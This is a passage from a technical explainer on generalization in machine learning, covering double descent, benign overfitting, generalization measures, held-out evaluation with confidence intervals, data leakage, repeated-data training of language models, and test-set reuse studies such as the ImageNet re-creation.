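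A small case shows why this choice helps. If a single training example has two features, both equal to 1, and a target of 1, then any two weights that add up to 1 fit it. Both (5, −4) and (1, 0) fit, but (½, ½) has the smallest sum of squares. The minimum-norm solution spreads weight over all the features that agree with the target. With 1,000 features, it comes close to averaging them, which cancels most of their noise. A method that used only the first 20 of the 1,000 features would fit the training data equally well but have the very high test error in the fourth row. Extra parameters therefore help only when combined with a good rule for choosing among the perfect fits.

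Gradient descent supplies such a rule by default. In linear regression, every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and if the weights start at zero, this leads to the minimum-norm solution. Researchers call this preference an implicit bias of the algorithm. Nobody has a formula for the implicit bias in deep networks, but something similar seems to happen there. Wilson shows double descent in an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100 as its layers get wider. He also tracks the network's effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights noticeably raises the loss. This number rises until the network fits the data, then falls together with the test loss.

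Wilson also traces descriptions of double descent back to 1989, long before deep learning. The shape of the curve also depends partly on what one plots on the horizontal axis. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reports a finding by Alicia Curth and colleagues that for several older methods, the curve returns to the traditional U-shape when one counts effective rather than nominal parameters. That analysis did not cover deep networks.

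### When fitting noise does no harm

Double descent is easier to explain than the fact that networks can fit wrong labels and still predict well. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimate that we understand about 95% of double descent and add that it has little to do with fitting noise. In the example above, when there are many features, they together determine y almost exactly, so there is hardly any noise left to fit.

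In one case with noisy targets, each of 100 training examples has a strong feature of variance 1, and the target is that feature plus noise of variance 1. Even the ideal predictor therefore has an average squared error of 1. Each example also has 100,000 weak features that are unrelated to the target and whose variances add up to 1. The minimum-norm solution fits all 100 noisy targets exactly, yet its test error is only about 1.01.

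The strong feature gets a weight close to 1, because using it fits what the examples have in common with the smallest weights. The leftover noise differs between examples, so the solution fits it using each example's own combination of weak features, spread so thinly that a new input hardly matches any of them. The fitted noise adds about n/D = 100/100,000 of the noise variance to the test error, where D is the number of weak features. With only 150 weak features of the same total variance, new inputs overlap much more with the fitted combinations, and the test error is about 3.

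Peter Bartlett and colleagues found general conditions under which the risk of the minimum-norm solution approaches that of the best predictor as the number of examples, n, grows. As Negrea and colleagues restate them, the data must have few strong directions compared with n, the total variance must be small compared with n times the largest variance in any one direction, and there must be far more weak directions than examples. This is usually called benign overfitting, though some authors prefer benign interpolation, where interpolation means fitting the training sample with zero error. Negrea and colleagues also prove that uniform convergence fails here for the fitted predictor but works for a stand-in, the same regression fitted to targets without noise.

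A predictor that overfits benignly has a small excess risk but can have a large generalization gap. The solution above has an excess risk of 0.01, but its training error is 0 and its test error is 1.01, so its gap is 1.01. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a predictor that fits noisy labels perfectly has a gap at least as large as the lowest achievable risk, however much data there is. Someone deciding whether to rely on such a predictor cannot use its training error to judge its performance, even though the predictor is nearly as good as possible.

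In image classification, fitting wrong labels does some harm, since test error in the random-label experiment rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. According to the lecture notes, most practical cases fall between benign and harmful, closer to benign, and nobody has a general criterion for when fitting noise is benign beyond least squares.

### Where deep networks put the noise

Litman and Guo extend the idea of harmless directions to deep networks in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026). They treat the network's outputs on all the training examples as one long list of numbers and track how training moves it. They call the directions in which training reduces the error the signal channel, and the directions in which it removes none the reservoir. They prove that error in the reservoir can't affect predictions on any test set, because training changes test predictions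 through the same weight updates that change the training outputs.

A different argument applies to noise in the signal channel. Training computes each step from a small random batch of examples. A real pattern pushes the weights in the same direction in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. Random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of training time.

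In a numerical test, they predicted the changes in test outputs from the changes in training outputs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 16.5%. The network's internal features changed a great deal during the run, a case that older theories of this type excluded by assuming that the features stay nearly fixed.

The theory is weaker for networks that fit their training data exactly. By definition, the reservoir contains only directions in which training removed no error. If a network has fitted every wrong label exactly, training has removed all of its error, so no noise is left in the reservoir. The explanation then depends entirely on the argument about batches. But a wrong label pushes the weights the same way in every pass over the data. To show that this push is small, Litman and Guo assume that replacing examples hardly changes the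 gradient in the noise directions. This assumption is a form of stability and is close to what the theory is supposed to explain.

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, start from average stability. They compare a training run on all n examples with runs that each leave one example out, and take the average difference in loss on the omitted example as an estimate of the gap. It follows the equation

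d(gap)/dt = −c(t)·gap + ε(t)

The term ε, which makes the runs diverge, measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ, divided by n − 1. The contraction factor c measures how strongly the shared examples reduce that divergence. Both shrink during training, so the gap stops growing. The solution matched measured gaps across several architectures and datasets, and for high-dimensional linear regression it agrees exactly with known results below, at and above the interpolation threshold.

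Yang and Chaudhari also give a toy case that shows how much general bounds can overestimate the gap. Each training example is one of two possible points, with equal probability. The gap comes from the rare training sets that miss one of the points, so it is of order 2⁻ⁿ, while standard bounds based on weight norms give n^(−1/2). But the equation's two factors have to come from an actual training run. The equation describes how the gap built up in that run, but does not explain why the gradients of correctly labeled pictures behave so much better than those of randomly labeled ones.

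### A preference for simple functions

The most common answer is that training favours simple functions and that real data have simple patterns. Wilson defends this view broadly and argues that nothing about the puzzle is peculiar to deep learning. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the power of x. It fits a line when the data lie on one, because using higher powers would incur a larger penalty, but it uses those powers to pass through every point when the data are pure noise. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias because it doesn't rule out any function.

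He also uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers a function directly from the data and favours smooth ones. Like neural networks, it fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even when some of the labels have been altered, and it still generalizes reasonably well, though its generalization gets steadily worse as more labels are altered.

The formal part of his argument is a variant of the finite-class bound from the previous section. There, every predictor got the same share of the allowed failure probability δ. One can instead choose a code before seeing the data and give larger shares to predictors with short descriptions. If f takes b bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ

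R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

This bound can be much tighter for a network trained on correct labels than for one trained on random labels. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all can hardly have a shorter description. Its penalty is then about 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network trained on correct labels that compresses to 10,000 bits would have a penalty of 0.26, or 26 percentage points. A later section covers bounds that researchers have computed this way.

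Wilson cites several experiments as evidence that trained networks are biased towards simple functions. Large language models generate sequences with shorter descriptions than small ones do, and larger networks have a lower effective dimensionality after training. In another experiment, researchers drew weights at random until they found networks that fitted the data. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained by gradient descent, which suggests that more of the weight settings that fit the data generalize than don't. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. He also accepts that deep learning is distinctive in other ways, such as its ability to learn useful representations of data.

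Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers of science, think this explanation is incomplete because it uses "simple" in a different sense from the classical theory. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of predictors, and a theorem connects low capacity of the class to a small generalization gap, even if every predictor in the class is complicated. In the newer accounts, an individual function is simple because it has small weights, is smooth or has a short description. Whether a function counts as simple then depends on the language used to describe it, since a different code can make a short description long. They know of no comparable theorem for such properties of a single function, so they regard the preference for simple functions as a substantive assumption about the data that only looks like a familiar principle of method.

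Wilson's bound seems to be a counterexample, since it applies to an individual function. They answer that the bound is tight only if the code chosen in advance happens to give short descriptions to functions that fit the data. That is correct, but the theorem holds for every code, so less remains to be explained than they suggest. We still need to explain why networks that fit real data are compressible under a code that somebody could have chosen beforehand.

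Some assumption about the data is hard to avoid. If a network always reaches zero training error, its gap equals its expected risk, so explaining the small gap means explaining why it predicts well. No theorem about the learning method alone can do that, because the labels might be random. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, but do not endorse, several ways to justify the assumption. The world itself might be simple, the people who collect and sort data might produce datasets with simple patterns, or the assumption might hold only in particular fields.

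### Reading the gap off the weights

If a simple network is one with small weights or a short description, we should be able to predict a trained network's gap by inspecting it. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures for doing this. Some use norms, which measure the size of the weights. Others use margins, or how far the correct class's score exceeds the next highest score. Still others use sharpness, which is how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss. Many researchers expect networks in flat regions of the loss, where sharpness is low, to generalize better because their weights can be described with less precision.

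Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested 40 measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers. Their main experiment used three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained each network until its loss on CIFAR-10 was about 0.01. They then scored each measure by Kendall's τ, which is computed over all pairs of networks. It is 1 if the network with the higher measure always has the larger gap, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if it always has the smaller gap.

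A measure could score well by detecting only a network's depth and otherwise guessing, which would give it a τ of 0.36 in this experiment. The researchers therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results. This reduces the depth-only measure's score to 0.11. The table gives both scores.

| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average τ with one setting changed |
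|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input (spectral norm) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| For comparison: the true gap plus random error of 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

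The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the results. Sharpness did best, and when one setting was changed, it ranked networks about as well as a slightly noisy measurement of the gap itself. The spectral bound was usually lower for networks with larger gaps, when it should have been higher. Nagarajan and Kolter had found that bounds of this kind can also grow with the number of training examples, n. In a five-layer network, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. They trained on one example at a time, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

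A measure that predicts the generalization gap well on average can still fail completely in some cases. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued that a theory is only as strong as its weakest case, and scored 24 measures by their worst result. For each of more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments on two image datasets, they checked whether a measure correctly predicted which of the two networks had the larger gap. Every measure was always wrong for at least one change of settings. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all had trouble predicting the effects of width and depth.

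This is a strict standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues use it to find out where a measure fails. They illustrate one cause of failure with a linear classifier that separates its training data with the widest possible margin. A valid bound on its risk grows with the length of its weight vector. Doubling all the weights after training doubles the bound but changes no prediction, so the risk stays the same. The length of the weight vector reflects how hard the data were to separate, as long as nobody rescales the weights after training. Sharpness has a related problem, because rescaling the layers of many networks can change their sharpness without changing the function they compute.

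*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) showed that when a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, no generalization bound can be tight in all cases. If a measure works well, it must therefore be because of something particular about the data or the training procedure.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested how generalization measures respond to small changes in training that hardly affect the network's performance. They trained a 50-layer network on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a common optimizer, one such measure, the path norm, started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the sample grew. With another optimizer, Adam, at the same learning rate, it started near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall.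 With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it was again above 100,000 for small samples and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the sample grew. The test error barely differed among the three set-ups.

In another test they increased the share of wrong labels, and the same tenfold change in learning rate reversed the path norm's trend. After the network had fit all its training data, the path norm also kept rising with Adam but slowly declined with the other optimizer.

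A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to these changes, but its value was almost the same for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, whose test errors differ widely. Zhang and Louis got better results from a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. It ranked the three datasets correctly and fell along with the test error as the sample grew. They compute it from a Gaussian process that approximates the network, so it doesn't depend on the optimizer or on the features a network learns during training. The average loss on held-out examples is still a much sharper estimate of any particular network's risk, but, as Dziugaite and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why the network generalizes.

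## How is the gap measured in practice?

Measuring the gap mainly means estimating the expected risk R, usually by scoring the trained model on examples kept out of training. This requires no theory of why the network generalizes, but the held-out examples must be new to the model in the same way as the inputs it will receive in use.

### Splitting the data

Suppose an engineer has 4,000 labeled messages for the phishing filter. The standard procedure has four steps.

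1. Split the messages at random into a training sample of 1,000, a validation set of 1,000 and a held-out set of 2,000.
2. Train several versions of the filter on the training sample, with different settings such as the learning rate and the size of the network.
3. Keep the version with the lowest error on the validation set.
4. Score that version once on the held-out set and once on the training sample, using the same loss, and subtract.

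If the chosen filter gets 20 training messages and 164 held-out messages wrong, its error rates are 2% and 8.2%, and the estimated gap is 6.2 percentage points. The engineer has to score the finished filter on the training sample again because the loss that software logs during training comes from earlier versions of the weights.

The validation error can't replace the held-out error, because picking the lowest of several errors introduces the selection bias described earlier. If 20 versions each have an expected risk of 8% and err on unrelated messages, the lowest validation error would typically be about 6.4%. A held-out set avoids this bias as long as nobody uses it to make choices.

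### How precise is the estimate?

Since the held-out messages had no influence on the filter, its errors on them behave like those of a predictor fixed in advance. The number of errors on m independent messages follows a binomial distribution. As Hsu (2023) shows in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, the held-out error rate then has a standard deviation of

√(R(f)·(1 − R(f)) / m)

Using 8.2% in place of the unknown R(f) gives a standard deviation of 0.61 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, from 7.0% to 9.4%. The training error adds no uncertainty, because R̂ is by definition the loss on that particular training sample, so the interval for the gap runs from 5.0 to 7.4 points. Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 3.0 points instead of 1.2, because it has to hold for every error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

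This difference matters most for models that seldom fail. Suppose a better filter makes 3 errors on 1,000 held-out messages.

| Method | 95% interval for the expected risk |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0% to 4.6% |
| Normal approximation (1.96 standard deviations) | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| Wilson interval | 0.10% to 0.88% |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval | 0.06% to 0.87% |

The exact interval, computed from the binomial distribution, runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. A filter with a true error rate of 0.87% would make three or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.06% would make three or more equally often. Hoeffding's upper limit is about five times as high. The normal approximation's interval includes negative error rates, and its upper limit is too low. If only the upper limit matters, we can put the whole 5% chance of missing the true rate on that side,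 which lowers the exact limit to 0.77%. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) argues that researchers should report their results with this binomial test set bound.

Language-model tests often have few questions, which makes the normal approximation less accurate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the normal interval shrinks to a single point. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals and considers the exact interval wider than necessary. But the exact interval guarantees at least the stated coverage, which may be worth the extra width when errors are dangerous. A later section covers models with no observed failures.

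### Test items that come in groups

All these intervals assume independent messages. If the 2,000 held-out messages come from 200 mailings of ten similar messages each, the filter will tend to get a whole mailing right or wrong. The variance of the error rate then grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states as

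1 + ρ·(k − 1)

where k is the number of messages per group and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The held-out set is then worth only 364 independent messages, and the margin grows from 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Engineers don't need to know ρ to make this correction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which is essentially

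SE² = (1/m²) · Σ over groups (Σ within the group (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄))²

where ℓᵢ is the loss on item i and ℓ̄ is the average loss. When errors in a group occur together, their deviations from the average add up before squaring. When they are unrelated, the deviations largely cancel. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the uncorrected 0.44. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, it was nearly twice the uncorrected figure.

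The correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a common rule that it tends to understate the error with fewer than about 50 groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small grouped tests and found that the clustered intervals were also too narrow, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

### Cross-validation

When labeled data are scarce, setting half of them aside for testing can leave too little for training. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts, trains five models on four parts each, and tests each model on the remaining part, so every example is used for testing once. The engineer then usually trains a final model on all the data and deploys it.

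The average of the five scores estimates how well the training procedure performs when given four-fifths as many examples. It does not measure the installed model, because all five scores come from other models. In an extreme case, the estimate can be far from the installed model's expected risk. Suppose a filter always gives the more common label in its training sample, and the sample contains 500 phishing and 500 ordinary messages. Leaving out one phishing message makes "ordinary" the more common label, so the filter gets the omitted message wrong. The same happens with every other message. Leave-one-out cross-validation therefore gives an error rate of 100%, although any filter that always gives the same answer has an expected risk of 50% on this mail.

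Confidence intervals are also harder to compute with five-fold cross-validation. Any two of the five training samples share three-quarters of their examples, so the five scores are not independent. *Cross-validation* (2021) mentions high-dimensional logistic regression as a case where the intervals cover the true error less often than they should. Researchers seldom use five-fold cross-validation on large networks, because training five of them takes too much compute.

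### Splits that leak

A random split underestimates the gap when the held-out examples resemble the training examples more than future inputs will. Suppose 40% of the held-out messages have a near-copy in the training sample. A memorizer that recognizes near-copies gets those right and guesses on the rest, so its held-out error is 30%. On mailings it has never seen, its error is 50%. The measured gap is therefore 20 points too small, and a larger held-out set from the same split would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

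Removing duplicates before splitting helps, but examples can share a source without being copies. Several scans of one patient, photographs from one camera or paragraphs of one document share features that a network can recognize. The remedy is to put all examples from the same source in either the training set or the held-out set. If the filter will be used on new mailings, its examples should be grouped by mailing.

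Time causes a similar problem. With a random split of a year's mail, the filter can learn about a scam from June messages and then be tested on a May message about the same scam. In use, it can learn only from past mail. Training on the earlier months and testing on the later ones avoids this, but the result then includes the effect of any change in the mail. To separate that effect from the gap, an engineer can also hold out some mailings from the training period. If the filter's error is 2% on the training sample, 8% on those mailings and 11% on later months, the gap is 6 percentage points and the shift term, the extra risk on the new distribution, is 3 percentage points.

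### Language models that see each text once

Developers of large language models often pass over most of their training text only once. In that case, the training log already contains an estimate of expected risk. Let w be the weights just before the model processes a new batch of text. They depend on earlier batches but not on this one. If the batches are independent draws from P, then

E[loss of w on the new batch, given w] = R(w)

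The batch is a small held-out set for the current model until the next update trains on it. The logged loss and the loss on a separate validation set therefore estimate the same quantity, so the difference between them is close to zero by construction.

That difference is not quite the gap defined at the start, which uses the finished model's loss on the whole training sample, including text from early in training. The log doesn't contain that loss, so engineers would have to run the finished model over its training text again to find out how much it had memorized. Finzi and colleagues describe the gap as extremely small for models trained with few passes over their data, but that is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the argument about batches.

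The argument also requires each new batch to contain text the model has not seen. If a web page appears in the corpus a hundred times, the model sees it repeatedly even in a single pass. Developers may also change the mixture of sources during training. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for such changes by letting each batch's distribution depend on time and on earlier batches. The logged loss then estimates the risk on the current mixture, which may differ from the text the model will process later.

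A near-zero gap in next-token loss also gives little information about other losses. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo3. They showed it solved sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose correct answer broke the pattern. The model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its pretraining loss and scores on common benchmarks looked stable.

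### Do fresh examples make a better model?

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) tested how much worse a network performs when it reuses training examples. They trained one copy of an image classifier on 50,000 pictures for 100 passes, and another for the same number of steps on 5 million pictures, using each picture once. The CIFAR-10 dataset has too few pictures for this, so they used an image generator to make six million similar ones and labeled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate.

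The two copies performed about equally well on new pictures, although the first could have a large generalization gap and the second had almost none. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, their soft errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. Soft error is one minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A large gap therefore meant that the first copy's training score no longer indicated how well it would do on new pictures, not that reusing the data had harmed the model.

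Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each comparison once the copy trained on repeated data reached 1% training error. Beyond that point, this copy has almost nothing left to learn from its sample, while the other keeps improving. The experiments covered only image classification. Later work on language models examined training for many more passes over the data.

### When the text repeats

From the second pass over the data on, the weights already depend on each batch, so the logged loss becomes an ordinary training loss. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), earlier work found that a few passes over the same text can reduce loss nearly as much as the same amount of fresh text, but that the returns then fall sharply. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), validation loss was still falling after 4 passes, but models trained mainly on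 next-token prediction overfitted with 128 passes.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models for many passes over small samples of web text. Training loss kept falling, while validation loss fell and then rose. On 100 million tokens, validation loss was lowest after 21 passes for the smallest models (11 million parameters) and after 6 for the largest (680 million). Averaging the outputs of several independently trained models reduced the rise, so part of it must come from errors that differ between runs.

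Validation loss can rise substantially when a model trains repeatedly on the same data. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a 134-million-parameter model made 32 passes over 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its validation loss reached a low of 4.97 nats per token after about 5 passes, then rose to 7.80 by the end. Replacing some of the input tokens with random ones during training cut the rise from 2.83 nats to 1.58. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), validation loss was lowest at pass 16 of 100 and later rose well above its level after the first pass.

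The number of safe passes depends on the corpus, the model and the training recipe. For a model of fixed size, Yang and colleagues found that the best number fell from 14 to 9 as the corpus grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports the opposite trend for diffusion language models, which learn to restore hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. These models began overfitting after more passes when they had more unique text. Both studies found that larger models overfit sooner. Yang and colleagues used no weight decay in these runs, whereas *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay for repeated data was 30 times the standard amount. With that setting, larger models kept reaching lower losses.

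Validation loss can rise without a model getting worse at its tasks. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* observed that task performance usually began to decline only well after the loss began to rise. As the first section showed, cross-entropy can rise steeply when a model becomes more confident in its errors, even if it makes no more of them. Developers therefore need to test models on held-out tasks as well as measure their loss on held-out text.

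A model that sees its pretraining text only once can still develop a gap in later training. Olmo 3's developers, for example, fine-tuned it for two passes over more than two million examples.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, prompts run out quickly. With 32 prompts per update, a set of 500 lasts for 16 updates and a set of 6,000 for 188. After that, the model trains on repeated prompts, and its training reward can rise without any improvement on new ones.

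Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared training sets of 6,000 and 500 prompts in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They trained language models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and varied how many answers the model attempted per prompt in each update. With 6,000 prompts, validation reward kept improving up to 512 attempts per prompt. With 500 prompts, the best number was 256, and 512 led to overfitting and a falling validation reward. More attempts give the model more feedback on the same prompts, but they can't replace new prompts.

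Cheng and colleagues scored their models on 300 validation problems with four answers each. The 1,200 answers are not independent, because some problems are harder than others. Miller recommends averaging the scores on each problem, then computing the standard error across problems. If the problems' success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 95% margin of error would be 4.0 points. Treating all 1,200 answers as independent would give only 2.8 points. Even with unlimited answers to the same 300 problems, the margin would be 3.3 points. Changes between two versions of a model are easier to detect, because both are scored on the same problems and much of the variation in difficulty cancels.

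### Estimating risk without labels

Labels are often the expensive part of a held-out set. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) showed how to estimate the test error of some image classifiers without them. They trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only random choices such as the starting weights or the order of the examples, and counted how often the two copies gave different labels to new pictures. The test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times this disagreement rate. The relation held roughly even when the networks had only 2,000 training pictures and got more than half of the test pictures wrong.

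That is surprising, because two copies that make identical mistakes never disagree. Calibration across many training runs explains it. Suppose a share q of all possible runs labels a certain kind of message "phishing" and the rest label it "ordinary". Two random runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If the runs are calibrated, a share q of these messages really is phishing. The probability that a message is phishing and a random run labels it "ordinary" is then q(1 − q). The probability that it is ordinary and the run labels it "phishing" is also q(1 − q), so the total error rate is 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. With q = 0.9, both rates are 18%.

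The estimate is reliable only if calibration holds on the new data, and checking that requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid. Kirsch and Gal (2022) make this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* and also find that calibration worsens as disagreement increases, so the estimate is least reliable where a warning would be most useful. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues had themselves found that, for pretrained networks, the relation did not hold when networks trained on photographs classified sketches or cartoons, or when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.

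Comparing different language models has a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. These questions made up about 22% of the test, and checking where the two models disagreed would have revealed almost none of those errors. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so disagreement may understate the risk most for the best models.

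In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models contradicted the human label on 38 items of one language test, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. This doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, because some items may be harder than others. When models agree on a wrong answer, for whatever reason, the error doesn't show up in their disagreement rate. A later section describes guarantees that use disagreement under stated assumptions.

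## When does a test score stop estimating expected risk?

A score on held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of expected risk only if those examples had no influence on the model. They can influence it if developers use earlier test scores to decide what to build next, or if test items end up in the training data. Researchers have looked for bias from reusing test sets in image classification and found little. Test items in the training data have inflated the scores of some language models by many points and those of others hardly at all.

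### Reusing a test set

Picking the best of k models by their scores on the same n test examples brings back the selection effect. If the models existed before anyone scored them, the finite-class bound still limits it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's test error lies within

√(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

of its expected risk. For k = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.3 percentage points.

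In practice, researchers look at a score, change the model and test it again, so the models are not fixed in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how misleading the scores can then become, using an attack on the leaderboard of a binary classification competition.

1. Submit k random lists of labels for the test items.
2. Keep each list with a reported error of at most 50%.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept lists give it.

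With 10,000 test items, the kept lists beat 50% accuracy by about 0.4 points on average, by chance. Each is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any test item, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final list scores about 57% with k = 1,000 and about 64% with k = 4,000, although the same method gets only 50% on new items. Blum and Hardt prove that the bias grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). For models fixed in advance, the margin would rise only from 2.3 to 2.4 points over the same increase in k.

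That margin doesn't cover the final list, because the earlier scores determined what went into it. A thousand scores, each above or below 50%, can lead to 2^1,000 different final lists. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 19 points.

Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin toss. They selected features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, with almost no gap between the two scores, although its true accuracy was 50%.

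Their remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the held-out set. For each model, the program works as follows.

1. It computes the model's average score on the training sample and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
3. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
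4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With Thresholdout, an analyst whose models don't overfit learns almost nothing about the held-out set and so can't fit models to it. The number of models Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with n, the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit stays well below n². In the experiment with random features, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 percentage points.

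Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. They suggest that researchers who care only about beating the record unknowingly follow roughly this rule, which might explain why reusing a test set often does little harm.

There is good evidence that reusing a test set does little harm in competitions. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions on Kaggle. The platform scores entries on a public test set throughout a competition and on a private one only at the end. Even among the leading entries, the likely effect of overfitting was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had test sets that were effectively very small or were not split off at random. One had 90 public test examples, and another had about 4,000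 that came from only seven people.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Kaggle can make this comparison because it reserves a second random sample from the same source. Researchers had used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet intensively for about ten years, and neither had such a reserve. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) therefore built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 unused pictures from the original source collection, matched the mix of keywords and followed the original labeling instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to check the labels.

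Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts. If P is the distribution behind the old test set and Q the one behind the new set, then

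old error − new error = [old error − R_P(f)] + [R_P(f) − R_Q(f)] + [R_Q(f) − new error]

They call the first bracket the adaptivity gap, the second the distribution gap and the third the "generalization gap". The last name can be confusing, because the third bracket is only the sampling error of the new test set and doesn't involve the training sample. The adaptivity gap is the bias from reuse, and the distribution gap is the shift term with its sign reversed.

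With 10,000 pictures, the sampling error is at most about 1 point at 95% confidence, far too little to explain the drop. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If adaptivity had caused the drop, later models, whose designers had seen more test scores, should have gained less on the new set than on the old one.

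Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to small differences in the data. As evidence, they compare three versions of the ImageNet test set drawn from the same pool of correctly labeled pictures. The versions differ in selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its labeled class. The average selection frequency for the original pictures was 0.71.

| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
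|---|---|---|
| To match the original distribution of selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A choice that most researchers would consider a detail of data cleaning thus changed accuracy by 14 points.

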